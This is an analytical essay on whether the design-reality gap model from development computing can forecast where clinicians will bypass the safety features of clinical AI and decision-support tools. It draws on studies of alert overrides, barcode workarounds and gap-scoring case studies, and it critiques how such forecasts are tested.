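# Does the design-reality gap predict that clinicians will bypass the safety features of medical AI?

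## What counts as a safety feature, a bypass and a prediction

The design-reality gap is a model from research on computing in developing countries. According to the model, an information system is more likely to fail the further its built-in assumptions are from the conditions where people use it. These assumptions fall under seven headings, including technology and staffing. Clinical decision support is software that gives a health worker advice or warnings about a particular patient. Some of it uses fixed rules, and a growing share uses AI. Designers add features to these tools to stop errors from reaching patients, but health workers often bypass them. Whether the gap model can predict where that will happen depends first on what counts as a safety feature, a bypass and a prediction.

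In this invented example, a nurse in a small clinic has thirty people waiting when a mother brings in a three-year-old with a cough and a fever. The nurse listens to the child's chest, counts the breaths, types "pneumonia" into the record system and picks an antibiotic. A red box covers the screen with the message "No oxygen reading. Measure before treating." The nurse can't take a reading because the clinic's only pulse oximeter, a clip that measures blood oxygen through a fingertip, broke in March. The box stays until someone presses "acknowledge". The nurse looks again at the child, who is pink, cross and pulling at the keyboard, then presses the button and prescribes the antibiotic.

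The designers of that warning assumed equipment the clinic did not have. It is harder to tell whether the nurse did anything wrong, and a log of button presses is not enough to decide. If the nurse had typed in a made-up reading of 98 per cent, no warning box would have appeared and the log would have shown no problem.

### Safety features

A safety feature is a part of a clinical AI system, or a required step around it, meant to stop an error from reaching a patient. One common design is the tiered alert. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version in AI Consult, a tool built on a large language model for Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or leave alone. Red brings up a pop-up that the clinician must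 view and acknowledge before going on. This design limits interruptions to the most likely or most serious harms.

The forced acknowledgement is a separate feature from the warning, and many systems don't require it. A hospital in Seoul, for instance, shows drug warnings as a line of text beside the order and requires no response. Forcing a click makes the warning harder to miss but doesn't ensure that anyone reads it.

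Other features act before the AI gives any advice. IDx-DR, an AI that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, can report disease detected, disease not detected or insufficient quality, according to the US clearance summary reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. The last output is an input check, which withholds a result when the photograph is too poor to read. Abstention is a related feature in which the input is readable but the model's confidence falls below a set level, so the case goes to a person. The nurse at the camera experiences both the same way, because each leaves the patient without an answer from the AI.

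The clearance also limits who may use the tool and for what. It covers health care providers examining adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and it names a single model of camera. *IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a 2020 article for American family doctors, notes that the clearance does not extend to diabetic eye screening in general. Such limits protect patients only if staff follow them or the software enforces them.

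Another safety feature is required human review. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* (2026) describes a Shenzhen hospital that uses a language model to suggest diagnoses in traditional Chinese medicine. Before anyone acts on a suggestion, software must compare it with the patient's symptoms and laboratory results. A physician with at least three years in the specialty must then accept it, reject it, or change it and record why. Nurses may reject the system's reminders about routine tasks, but they must consult a physician before overriding a diagnosis or treatment.

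In Europe, such review is partly required by law. The compliance guide *The EU AI Act* (2026) interprets Articles 14 and 26(2) of the Act as requiring human oversight, and says the overseers need both the authority and the technical means to switch a system off. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, recommends that buyers check before signing a contract whether a patient or clinician can stop the output from taking effect until a human has reviewed it. In these designs the power to override is itself the safety feature, so a high override rate could mean that the safeguard is working.

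### Ways round them

A bypass is any use of a system, or avoidance of it, that stops a safety feature from doing its job. The older literature mostly uses the term "workarounds", meaning informal ways of getting work done that depart from the procedure the system prescribes. Much of its detail comes from *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008), which catalogued 15 kinds of workaround by observing and interviewing staff at five American hospitals where nurses scan a patient's wristband and the drug packet before giving a dose. These systems contained no AI, but the same categories apply easily to systems that do.

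Workarounds and bypasses overlap, but they are not the same. A workaround can leave every safeguard intact, and some workarounds help the patient. *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* (2017) mentions physicians who deliberately order the wrong drug because the resulting alert will suggest the right one. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* (2021) limits workarounds to changes made by the system's users, so a manager who disables an alert has bypassed a safety feature, but the change doesn't count as a workaround.

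Bypasses of clinical AI take six main forms:

- Overriding without good reason. An override means seeing an alert or recommendation and proceeding against it.
- False or minimal entries. The made-up oxygen reading is one. Koppel and colleagues found copies of patients' barcodes stuck to doorjambs, scanners and nurses' belt rings, where a successful scan proves nothing about who is in the bed.
- Use after the decision. Some Penda clinicians wrote up their notes late, so a patient might already have gone to collect medicines when the AI's feedback arrived.
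- Leaving the system. Staff go back to paper, never open the tool, or give the drug without scanning anything.
- Review in name only. Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a high-risk drug, and some second nurses confirmed it without looking. Over-reliance, which means accepting an AI output without the check that the safety design assumes, produces the same empty signature with no intention to dodge anything.
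- Switching off or re-tuning. Nurses silenced the alarms on their scanners. Managers can do more, because they can change what triggers an alert for everyone.

Re-tuning a safety feature is harder to classify. Penda's managers relaxed the threshold at which an incomplete patient history set off a red alert, because acting on every such alert would have required too large a change in how their clinicians write notes. That is a bypass only if the looser threshold lets through errors that the alert existed to catch. Otherwise it is a repair, which the gap model calls an improvisation, meaning a local change that brings the system and the work closer together. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) gives a clearer example from Google's eye-screening trial in Thailand. Patients whose photographs the AI marked "ungradable" had been getting automatic referrals to an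 ophthalmologist. The team changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed those photographs and the patients' medical records first, which kept a check in place and spared some patients an unnecessary trip.

Most of the research is on overrides, probably because computers can count them. Other bypasses leave records that look like good practice, such as a completed field, a signature or a fall in the number of alerts. Override counts are also ambiguous. Penda tracks the share of visits in which the last alert of any category stayed red, and Korom and colleagues point out that a high figure could mean clinicians never saw the alerts, saw them but did not read them, or read them and decided not to act on them.

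### Justified and unjustified overrides

For *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed the medical records behind 382 drug alerts in the emergency department of the Seoul hospital with the in-line warnings. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged whether each alert suited the patient and whether the doctor had responded well.

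| | Response appropriate | Response inappropriate | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert relevant to the patient | 13 (followed) | 15 (overridden) | 0 |
| Alert not relevant | 340 (overridden) | 8 (followed) | 6 |

Doctors overrode 355 of the 382 alerts (93 per cent), but 340 of those overrides were justified because the rule behind the alert took no account of the individual patient. Only 28 alerts were worth heeding, and doctors overrode 15 of them, which is the most important figure for safety (top row).

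There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The researchers drew their sample from 20 drug alerts that doctors overrode often, which pushes the rate up. The raters also agreed only modestly on whether a doctor had responded well (a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The hospital's log had classed 182 of the 382 alerts as not overridden, but in many of those cases the doctor had dropped the order when the warning appeared and then entered the same prescription again within 48 hours.

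Override figures from one department are a poor guide to those in another. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of alerts. The share of overrides that reviewers found appropriate ranged from 29 to 100 per cent. It was at least 63 per cent for allergy warnings, but ranged from zero to 95 per cent for warnings about interacting drugs. Whether an override is appropriate also matters for patients, since all five studies that looked at harm from drugs found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

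When an AI's advice is more accurate, rejecting it can be wrong more often than right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 images, first alone and three months later with an AI's answer in view. Clinicians whose first diagnosis had differed from the AI's rejected its advice in 104 cases, and the final diagnosis was right in only 33 of them. In the 395 cases where clinicians accepted the advice, the final diagnosis was right in 379. The test used still images, with no patient present. The AI alone was right on 95 per cent of the main diagnoses, whereas 7 per cent of the Seoul alerts were relevant, and that difference probably explains most of the reversal.

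Some overrides are postponements. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of its 1,243 firings, and the reason they chose most often was that they would recheck the blood pressure, which a careful clinician might well do. A study that measures only clicks misses the difference between postponing and dismissing. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (2026), for example, codes acknowledging, deferring and dismissing an alert as no meaningful action. Other alerts malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) lists one, intended for staff admitting patients to hospital, that went off when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

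*Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a paper with a company-affiliated author, goes further and argues that overrides should not be treated as system failure at all. It treats each override as expert judgement, a record that a clinician preferred another action in this patient's situation, and says developers should train on it. That seems right for the nurse who looked again at the child, but it does not work for a nurse who dismisses an alert unread because of alert fatigue, the inattention that too many irrelevant alerts produce. The click is identical in both cases, so someone has to find out why the nurse made it.

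Judging an override means reading the patient's record against criteria fixed beforehand, preferably without knowing who made the decision or what the outcome was. For *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014), reviewers judged 300 overrides without knowing how often each prescriber overrode alerts. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audits the decisions of AI systems. It judges each decision on the evidence available when it was made, because knowing the outcome invites hindsight bias, and this rule suits human decisions just as well. The nurse's click will look reckless if the child with the cough gets worse overnight and sensible if the child recovers. A fair reviewer would ask how fast the child was breathing and how far away the nearest working oximeter was when the nurse clicked.

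### What a prediction has to do

Predicting bypass means saying, before a tool goes into use, which of its safety features people will bypass. Someone must then measure, independently of the forecast, which features people did bypass. The forecast must also score better than one based only on the base rate, meaning how common bypass is.

The Seoul figures show why that last condition matters. A forecaster with no theory who predicted that doctors would override every alert would have been right 355 times out of 382. One who predicted that nobody would override an alert without good reason would have been right 367 times, but would have missed all 15 overrides that lacked one. A gap score should therefore be judged by how well it separates the cases where clinicians bypass a safety feature from those where they don't, rather than by how often it is right. Suppose a tool with an oxygen check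 goes into 20 clinics and staff in 10 of them end up bypassing the check. Ten clinics chosen at random would include about five of those. If an assessor scored the mismatch at each clinic in advance, the ten with the worst scores would need to include clearly more than five.

The gap score and the outcome measure can easily lose their independence without anyone noticing. If an assessor marks a clinic down because its staff find the alerts a nuisance, and the outcome measure is a survey of whether they do, the two will agree even if the theory is wrong. The same problem arises when one person scores the gap and later decides which overrides were unjustified.

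Explaining a failure afterwards is much easier than predicting it. Every clinic has some mismatch with the software it uses, and once a safety check has failed, an investigator will find a mismatch that fits. If a nurse clicked through the check in a clinic with a broken oximeter, the oximeter looks like an obvious cause. But nobody writes up the clinic where the oximeter also broke and the staff borrowed one from the pharmacy. A model built only from clinics where the check failed can explain every failure and still be useless for predicting which clinics will have one.

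Work on clinical AI uses "predict" more loosely than this. *Checklist Approach to Developing and Implementing AI in Clinical Settings* (Owoyemi, 2025) presents a framework meant to help teams "predict the likely success" of a system, with a checklist that includes questions about workflow, staff resistance and alert fatigue. The study tested the checklist by asking a panel of health care professionals whether its questions were relevant. The panel agreed almost unanimously that they were, but the study did not compare any team's answers with whether its tool succeeded.

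Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026), in *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, come closer to the subject. They surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital. Their statistical model used measures such as alert fatigue and moral distress to identify, with acceptable accuracy, the nurses who strongly intended to override AI alerts. The nurses reported their intentions in the same questionnaire and at the same sitting as these measures, and the researchers had no logs of what each nurse did when an alert appeared.

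## How the design-reality gap model works

Anyone using the mismatch between design and reality to predict whether clinicians will bypass safety features must first describe that mismatch, preferably before the software arrives. Richard Heeks of the University of Manchester developed a method for this over several papers, the first of which was about health care. Heeks, Mundy and Salazar (1999) called the mismatch a conception-reality gap in *Why Health Care Information Systems Succeed or Fail*.

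Heeks's later papers use the name design-reality gap. *Failure, Success and Improvisation of Information Systems Projects in Developing Countries*, which became a journal article in 2002, extends the argument beyond health care. In *Health information systems* (2006), Heeks recommends using the model to explain failures and to assess risk in advance.

"Failure" here means the failure of a whole system, and the 1999 paper lists four kinds. In a total failure, the organisation never puts the system into use or abandons it at once. A partial failure leaves major goals unmet or has serious unwanted effects. In the other two kinds, the system works for a year or so and then lapses, or works at the pilot site but nowhere else. A bypassed safety feature fits best under partial failure, but it can easily go unnoticed there. The staff of the invented clinic might happily use their record system all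 day while clicking past the oxygen warning every time. A correct forecast that the system would survive would not have told anyone whether staff would bypass the warning.

### Seven dimensions, two systems

Heeks and colleagues sort a design's assumptions under seven headings, whose initials spell ITPOSMO, and introduce them with two cases. In the first, ComputerLink connected 26 people with AIDS, all living at home, to one another and to an electronic encyclopaedia about the disease. Each patient used it about 300 times in six months. In the second, a British hospital tried to introduce an expert system (software that applies specialist knowledge to a decision) for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The hospital abandoned the pilot.

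| Dimension | ComputerLink | Expert system for colonoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Patients could search the encyclopaedia or ask each other | Produced statistics that few people in the hospital wanted |
| Technology | Basic PCs, simple software, existing network links | Needed much more powerful equipment than the hospital had |
| Processes | Supported the ways patients already sought information and company | Automated many decisions that people were making |
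| Objectives and values | Offered contact and information that patients said they valued | Medical staff feared automation, and senior managers had other priorities |
| Staffing and skills | One project nurse, now and then, and few new skills for patients | Relatively hard for the hospital's staff to use |
| Management systems and structures | Fitted existing health services | Little gap |
| Other resources (time and money) | US$350 of equipment per patient, with access at any hour | Slow and costly to run |

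Nurses and patients supplied most of the ideas behind ComputerLink, whereas technical staff conceived most of the colonoscopy system. Heeks and colleagues argue that whichever group dominates the design work builds its own view of the job into the software. A design team could easily have guessed wrong about how patients would use ComputerLink. Patients used the email and the public forum more than 10,000 times but opened the encyclopaedia fewer than 800 times, so a design with only an encyclopaedia would have missed most of what they wanted. They also logged in as often between 10 p.m. and 3 a.m. as between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m.

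These cases illustrate the model well but do little to test it. Heeks and colleagues knew both outcomes when they described the gaps, and their source for the colonoscopy system is a master's dissertation. The systems also had different purposes. ComputerLink helped patients do something they already wanted to, while the colonoscopy system took decisions away from doctors, who might have resisted it however well it ran.

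The 1999 paper describes the seven dimensions as "necessary and sufficient" for understanding these gaps, a claim that a study guide to Heeks's 2002 argument invites students to question. The dimensions are broad. Objectives and values, for instance, can cover fear of redundancy, professional pride and a manager's lack of interest. Almost any problem fits under at least one dimension, which makes the list useful as a prompt for finding problems but hard to prove incomplete. Some problems fit under several. A nurse who keeps getting irrelevant warnings has an information problem, because the warnings do not suit the patients, and a time problem, because each one takes a few seconds to dismiss.

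### Where large gaps tend to arise

Heeks and colleagues identify three situations in which they expect large gaps. One is the transfer of a system between countries, especially from a rich country to a poor one. For example, an aid-funded project in the Philippines tried to introduce an information system for field health services. Its planners followed a Western model that assumed skilled programmers and project managers, sound technical infrastructure and a need for the kind of reports American health organisations use. The Philippine setting had none of these, and the system failed.

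In the model's terms, the Philippine planners misjudged staffing twice, technology once and information once. The account comes from a 1995 case study by R. Jayasuriya, who blamed the habit of assuming that what suits developed countries will suit others. The account is about a project's failure, and the 1999 retelling does not describe what individual health workers did when the system required something they couldn't supply.

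An assessor has to look at the particular clinic, because its country is only a rough guide to local conditions. Heeks (2003), in *Causes of E-Government Success and Failure*, warns that a system designed for New Delhi is unlikely to suit Johannesburg, although both are big cities in developing countries. The 1999 paper calls its own list of national differences stereotypes, and points to the large difference between health care in Beverly Hills and in South Central Los Angeles.

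Moving a system from private to public hospitals carries a similar risk. According to Heeks and colleagues, public hospitals tend to have older equipment, fewer nurses and technical staff, and less interest in the cost of each patient. Britain's Resource Management Initiative faced both this gap and a gap between countries. Its timetable was so short that the National Health Service took most of its nursing software from American private hospitals and adapted it only a little. That software assigned costs to individual patients according to the care they received, and it assumed American ways of nursing. Fewer than 30 per cent of hospitals ever got their nursing systems fully working. Even with a system in place, ward sisters commonly drew up the staff roster at home because the computer couldn't handle the complexity of rostering.

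The remaining situation can arise without any transfer. Designers often work from the official account of a job, in which people follow rules and record everything, while the people doing the job work more informally. The 1999 paper quotes C. Westrup's study of a hospital where nurses said they wrote a care plan for each patient, as their profession expects, and asked for care planning in their new computer system. In practice they mostly skipped the plans, which took time and weren't needed for most nursing. The new system didn't work properly without the plans, so nurses had to write them, and the work took longer than before. An intensive care system that stamped the time on every entry created a similar conflict between rule and practice.

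Gaps between rule and practice are important for safety features because a required check often copies a written protocol. They are also easy to miss. An assessor who asked Westrup's nurses whether they wrote care plans would have heard "yes" and recorded no gap. To find these gaps, Heeks and colleagues recommend watching people work, letting them try prototypes, and encouraging them to say how their real work differs from the official version. They also warn against calling informal practice irrational. A nurse who puts off paperwork to treat a critically ill patient, for example, has a good reason.

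### How an assessor makes a score

The 1999 paper concedes that there is "no straightforward method" for analysing a gap. The simplest approach, which Heeks used in 2002, is to rate each dimension low, medium or high. Makumbani and Tsibolane (2024), in *Design-Reality Gap Analysis of Health Information Systems Failure*, applied such ratings to a patient record system that had collapsed at a South African public hospital. They interviewed eight staff members and rated the gap in objectives low. Two senior clerks told them the system had served its purpose. They rated the gap in staffing and skills high. The system ran on Linux, and nobody at the hospital knew how to maintain it after the supplier's contract expired.

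The hospital did not have that skills gap when it installed the system in 1999, because it could manage without Linux skills of its own while the supplier was under contract. The data it recovered run to November 2022. A score made at installation would have gone out of date during the system's use, just as the invented clinic's score would have in March, when the oximeter broke.

The interviews also show how much a rating depends on who gives it. The hospital's deputy director of information technology rated the data 90 per cent accurate, while staff who dealt with patients generally rated its quality as low. The eight interviewees included one nurse and no doctors, although doctors were the group that reportedly found the system too time-consuming. The study guide for Heeks's *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* raises the same problem in a question about whether a project has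 just one design and just one reality. *Assessment of e-government projects*, an article on large government systems in India, finds gap analysis useful but inadequate for systems this complex. It calls for a separate analysis of a system's suppliers and its intended users.

In a later version of the method, which Heeks published online in 2008, the assessor scores each of the seven dimensions from zero to ten, based on how far the new design's requirements are from what the hospital has now. Zero means no difference, and the highest possible total is 70. Mars (2014), in *Tele-Education in South Africa*, scored a service at the University of KwaZulu-Natal that teaches doctors in distant hospitals by video link. Mars did this more than ten years after the service began, but tried to describe conditions as they were at the start.

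| Dimension | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 1 | Same teaching material as before, with some slides to edit |
| Technology | 7 | Equipment in place, but staff not trained on it or used to it |
| Processes | 2 | Little change, though distant participants might feel left out |
| Objectives and values | 1 | Shared aims, though some people might dislike the technology |
| Staffing and skills | 7 | No support staff at distant sites, and no technical training for doctors and nurses |
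| Management systems and structures | 5 | Distant sites depended on local managers and the provincial health department |
| Other resources | 5 | The university could support its own sites but not many of the others |
| **Total** | **28** | |

A total of 14 or less suggests success. Mars's total of 28 falls on the border between the band for projects that might fail partially and the band for projects that might fail totally unless someone closes the gaps.

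A few points on one dimension can move a project into a different band, and the dimensions overlap. Mars gave technology a 7 even though the equipment was already in place, because staff had no training on it. That lack of training also contributed to the 7 for staffing and skills. Had Mars counted training only under staffing and given technology a 1, the total would have been 22, well inside the milder band. Neither choice is wrong, so two careful assessors could easily differ by six points.

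Adding the scores together also lets good conditions cancel out bad ones, which is a more serious problem for predicting bypass. Suppose an assessor at the invented clinic gives technology an 8 because there is no working oximeter, and gives each of the other six dimensions a 1. The total is 14, which suggests success. That may well be right for the record system as a whole, but the nurse still cannot honestly satisfy the oxygen check. One missing instrument can completely defeat a safety feature while barely affecting the total. To forecast bypass, an assessor would need to score each safety feature separately and give more weight to the worst dimension than to the sum. The method as Mars describes it includes neither step.

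### Software that imposes and software that supports

In their 1999 paper, Heeks and colleagues also rank types of software by how much they require of an organisation. Applications that impose a way of working, such as decision support, are at one end. Such software is designed on the assumption that staff record certain information, that decisions follow certain steps and that managers support those steps. If the organisation doesn't already work that way, the software has to change how it works. Word processing is at the other end, because it supports whatever people already do and requires very little of them. Heeks and colleagues expect applications that support existing work to succeed in a wider range of places, and cite the spread of word processing and email in health care as a sign of this.

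This ranking puts all clinical decision support at high risk from the start. That is a useful warning for a buyer, but it doesn't help predict which safety features staff will bypass, since nearly all of those features belong to decision support. Ranking the features themselves seems more useful. A line of warning text beside a drug order, as in the Seoul hospital, imposes less on staff than a pop-up that blocks the screen until someone responds. Under the model, the line of text should cause less trouble. Perhaps it does, but the Seoul doctors still overrode most of the sampled alerts, and a warning that fits smoothly into someone's work is also easy to ignore.

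Heeks and colleagues suggested that software could move towards the supporting end by imitating ordinary practice more closely. Their examples include free-text notes with a search function, pen and voice input, and mobile computing. They added that many health systems might have to become more technically sophisticated to do this, and language models seem to fit that description. Older decision support usually needs coded entries, so somebody has to turn "hot, off her food, breathing fast" into items from a menu, whereas a language model can use the words as written. If the 1999 argument is right, this should narrow the gaps in information and skills.

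A tool that reads free text can still have a design-reality gap, because it has built-in assumptions about what a good note contains and what a good clinician does next. AI Consult works from the notes that Penda's clinicians write, but its alerts about incomplete histories still set a higher standard than the managers thought practical. On the 1999 ranking, such a product belongs near the supporting end for how it takes in information and near the imposing end for the advice it gives.

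### Improvising

An organisation can narrow a gap by changing the design, for example by removing functions that need skills nobody has. It can also change its own conditions by training staff, hiring more of them or finding money. Heeks and colleagues add the option of "freezing" a dimension, which means leaving it as it is. For instance, a hospital might keep its existing computers and change only how people work. Heeks reported in 2006 that local improvisations, whether changes to the design or to the organisation, underpin the cases where health information systems succeed.

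The KwaZulu-Natal teaching service made many such changes. Staff altered the design by pointing the camera at the projection screen when they had no software for sending slides over the video link. The service altered local practice by sending a technician to each new site for the first four to six weeks to teach the doctors to make the connection themselves. The organisers worked by the rule that "no-one must do extra work". Presenters filled their slides with tiny print and few followed the guidelines on legibility, so the technician began asking for the slides a day early and correcting them. The check on legibility survived because the service no longer relied on presenters to do it.

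Staff sometimes want to change their working practice rather than the software. *Integration of a Digital Health Intervention Into Immunization Clinic Workflows in Kenya*, an evaluation of an electronic vaccination register, found that health workers were more satisfied when the register matched their workflow. They also wanted to drop the paper forms and enter data only electronically, which would narrow the gap by moving daily practice towards the design.

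Improvisation and bypass can look alike because both depart from the designers' plan. In the invented clinic, the nurse could borrow the pharmacy's oximeter, which changes the conditions. The software team could add a "no oximeter available" button that asks for a count of the child's breaths and advises referral above a certain rate, which changes the design but keeps a check in place. Typing in a false reading bypasses the check without changing either the conditions or the design.

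Not every clinic can improvise well. Heeks and colleagues point out that techniques for narrowing gaps depend on certain conditions. Involving users in design, for example, is unlikely to work where staff lack the confidence to speak, senior people won't share power or nobody has the time. These problems are often found where new software fits worst, so a large initial gap may also be slow to close.

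### Change, risk and the purpose of a safety feature

If the risk of failure rises with the gap, the safest system is one that matches its surroundings exactly, but Heeks and colleagues point out that such a system would change nothing, so there would be no reason to buy it. They describe a trade-off in which a smaller change is more likely to succeed but brings smaller benefits. The London Ambulance Service tried to change a great deal at once, and its computerised dispatch system broke down within hours of starting. An inquiry blamed the speed and depth of the change. A British hospital deliberately kept changes to culture, work, information and finance small when it introduced electronic patient records, and it succeeded. However, Heeks and colleagues note that a bigger change does not necessarily bring a bigger benefit, so an organisation can take on a large risk for little benefit.

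The model's trade-off concerns whole systems. Applying it to a single safety feature is an inference, but it follows quite directly. A safety feature exists to make people act differently than they otherwise would, at least some of the time. If every nurse already measured oxygen in every child with a cough, an oxygen check would protect nobody. A safety feature therefore needs some gap between its design and current practice to be useful. The size of that gap depends on the error it is meant to prevent. A reminder that catches an occasional lapse requires staff to do only what they normally do, whereas a check that introduces a new routine requires them to change much more.

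Designers thus intend part of the gap around a safety feature, and the rest is an accident of the clinic's location. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the feature would still protect patients if the design were changed to remove the gap. If the oxygen check fails because it accepts readings from only one brand of oximeter, accepting other brands would close the gap without harming any patient. If it fails because the nurses consider a reading unnecessary in a child who looks well, the designers could close the gap only by dropping the check for such children, including the few with dangerously low oxygen.

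Staff objections don't show whether a gap helps or harms patients. Heeks and colleagues divide the effects of imposing formal systems on health workers into three groups. Some effects are good for patients. They cite research in which 20 to 50 per cent of major treatment decisions made little or no use of the evidence, and they regard resistance in such cases as defence of habit and professional autonomy. Other effects are harmful, as when a system for use in consultations kept steering the conversation back to the patient's past problems and left no room for the patient's feelings and thoughts. The remaining effects could be good or bad, because a uniform rule may help a poor practitioner and hinder a good one. A gap score measures how far the design is from current practice, but not which of the two is better for the patient.

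Corruption can create a gap that nobody should close by changing the design. In *Steering e-Government Projects from Failure to Success*, Lessa, Negash and Belachew studied a land records system in an Ethiopian city and found that public servants still sometimes bypassed it for personal gain. They also found a relatively serious gap in objectives and values. Redesigning the software to fit those officials' objectives would have let the corruption continue.

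If all 20 clinics in the oxygen-check example have working oximeters, the gap in working practice will be widest where staff hardly ever measure oxygen, so the model predicts that staff there will bypass the check most often. Those are also the clinics where the check could do the most good. A manager who used the scores only to avoid risk would switch the check off there. Using the scores to decide where to send a trainer first would make more sense.

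## Whether gap scores have forecast failure

Heeks and colleagues claimed in 1999 that the risk of failure rises with the gap between a system's design and current conditions. To test that claim, researchers would score projects first and then wait to see which failed. But Lessa and colleagues observe that most studies of e-government failure in developing countries start after the event. The health cases described so far were also studied after the event.

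### A service that outlived its score

The video teaching service at the University of KwaZulu-Natal has a full set of scores and a known outcome. Mars gave it a total of 28, on the border of the band that includes total failure. But the service had been running since 2001 and was offering more than 1,400 hours of teaching a year by the time Mars scored it, and Mars thought it looked sustainable.

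Mars states that nobody assessed the risk during planning and that the scoring came "after the fact". Mars had also helped start the service and, because the project had worked, might have been expected to remember the early gaps as small, so a score as high as 28 is surprising. Mars concluded only that the risks were "not perhaps as great as might be expected" for a project with so little planning.

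A defender of the model can reply that the staff closed the gaps as they went along, for example by sending technicians to each new site. Heeks does describe the successful introduction of a health system as a series of changes to both design and reality until the two roughly match. The reply is fair, but it weakens the score as a forecast, since two hospitals could start with the same 28 points and get different results because one had a good technician. The wording of the bands also makes the forecast harder to check. In the band above 28, a project "might" fail totally, or might well fail partially unless someone acts to close the gaps. Either outcome fits this forecast, because a success can be explained by saying that someone closed the gaps. A testable forecast would need a probability and a date, such as a 70 per cent chance that the hospital will have stopped using the system within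 three years.

Mars's account also includes a comparison that would make a better test. The video equipment came from a national telemedicine system that South Africa started in 1999, with 29 pilot sites in six provinces. Most of its services failed within two years. KwaZulu-Natal had nine sites, meant for remote ultrasound and eye care, but when the university's team visited them, nobody was planning any such service. Several hospitals had unplugged the equipment and put it in storage. The university got permission to move some of it and use it for teaching, which succeeded under the same health department. Mars scored only the teaching use. An assessor could test the model by scoring both uses without knowing which had survived.

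The scores for separate dimensions matched events better than the total did. Staffing got a 7, and it remained a problem. The first people appointed to look after the equipment included secretaries and a store foreman, who had other work to do. In 2008 a joint committee agreed that three nurses at each site should spend up to a quarter of their time on it, but by 2014 the health department had still not put this into effect. Management got a 5, and some hospital administrators cut off the service by not paying the telephone bill, because they did not realise that the video ran over a phone line. Mars knew about these problems when choosing the scores, so the match does not count as successful prediction. It does suggest that a high score on one dimension may be better at locating trouble than the total is at forecasting the end of a project.

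### The nearest things to a forecast

A non-exhaustive search of the literature found no study that scored gaps before launch and then compared the scores with outcomes. Several studies come close in some respects.

Lessa and colleagues chose to study the Ethiopian land records system while the city was still introducing it. They drew on four groups of stakeholders and found more serious gaps in management, staffing, and objectives and values, and less serious ones in parts of the system itself. They proposed a plan to close the gaps. But the system had already partly failed when they began. To use their findings as a forecast, someone would have to go back and check whether the parts with the worst gaps had stalled.

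Other researchers have studied gaps before a system existed. In *Towards design of citizen centric e-government projects in developing country context*, Kyakulumbye, Pather and Jantjies (2019) interviewed policy makers in Uganda and held focus groups with possible users in one district's health sector. They found a wide gap between what the planners intended and what citizens wanted. They measured the gap at the right time, but the study has no later outcome to compare it with.

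Heeks has also used the model before outcomes were known. The 2006 paper on health systems pilots it as a tool for assessing and reducing risk, and Heeks had earlier described a real e-government project that used it to lower risk. This is probably the model's best practical use, but it is a poor test. If managers read a bad score, fix the problem and succeed, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or helped them avoid failure. A fair test would need some projects whose managers never saw their scores.

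Tanzania's health ministry acted on a similar idea without using scores. Ishijima, Mapunda and colleagues report in *Challenges and opportunities for effective adoption of HRH information systems* (2015) that the ministry turned down ready-made software for tracking health workers because earlier systems designed by outsiders had not fitted. Local developers instead studied how staff did the work and then built two systems. They tried one system in ten districts, where they found weak internet connections, power cuts and poor computer skills, and later extended it to all 25 mainland regions. Ishijima and colleagues, who included ministry staff, give some of the credit to a smaller design-reality gap. That may well be right, but the ministry also had Japanese funding, ran three-day training courses and sent support teams to every site twice a year, and there was no comparison group without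 these things.

*E-Government Information Systems (IS) Project Failure in Developing Countries* (Nyansiro, Mtebe and Kissaka, 2021) has the widest coverage, with 64 articles and reports reviewed. It sorts causes of failure under the model's seven dimensions but does not score any project. Four of the eight search phrases contained "failure" and one contained "success". The review can therefore show which gaps occur in failed projects, but not how often successful projects have the same gaps.

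### How often "failure" is right anyway

A forecast of failure is easy to get right when most projects fail. In the 2002 article, Heeks estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of information systems projects in industrialised countries fail totally and between a third and three-fifths fail partially, which means that 53 to 85 per cent fail in one way or the other. *The Origins of Failure* (Masiero, 2016) reports Heeks's 2003 estimates for e-government in developing countries, which were 35 per cent total failure and 50 per cent partial failure. Kyakulumbye and colleagues cite more recent figures from the 2018 CHAOS report, a survey of software projects that counts projects as "challenged" if, for example, they finish late, over budget or with features missing.

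| Estimate | Total failure | Partial failure | Always forecasting "failure" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrialised countries (Heeks, 2002) | 20–25% | 33–60% | 53–85% |
| E-government in developing countries (Heeks, 2003) | 35% | 50% | 85% |
| Software projects (CHAOS, 2018) | 19% | 52% "challenged" | about 70% |

These figures are rough, and Heeks wrote in 2006 that the evidence on how often health information systems succeed or fail was weak. They still provide a baseline for judging gap scores. Anyone who predicted failure for five randomly chosen developing-country projects, without looking at any of them, would be right about all five 44 per cent of the time (0.85⁵). A handful of failed projects with large gaps is therefore very weak evidence for the model.

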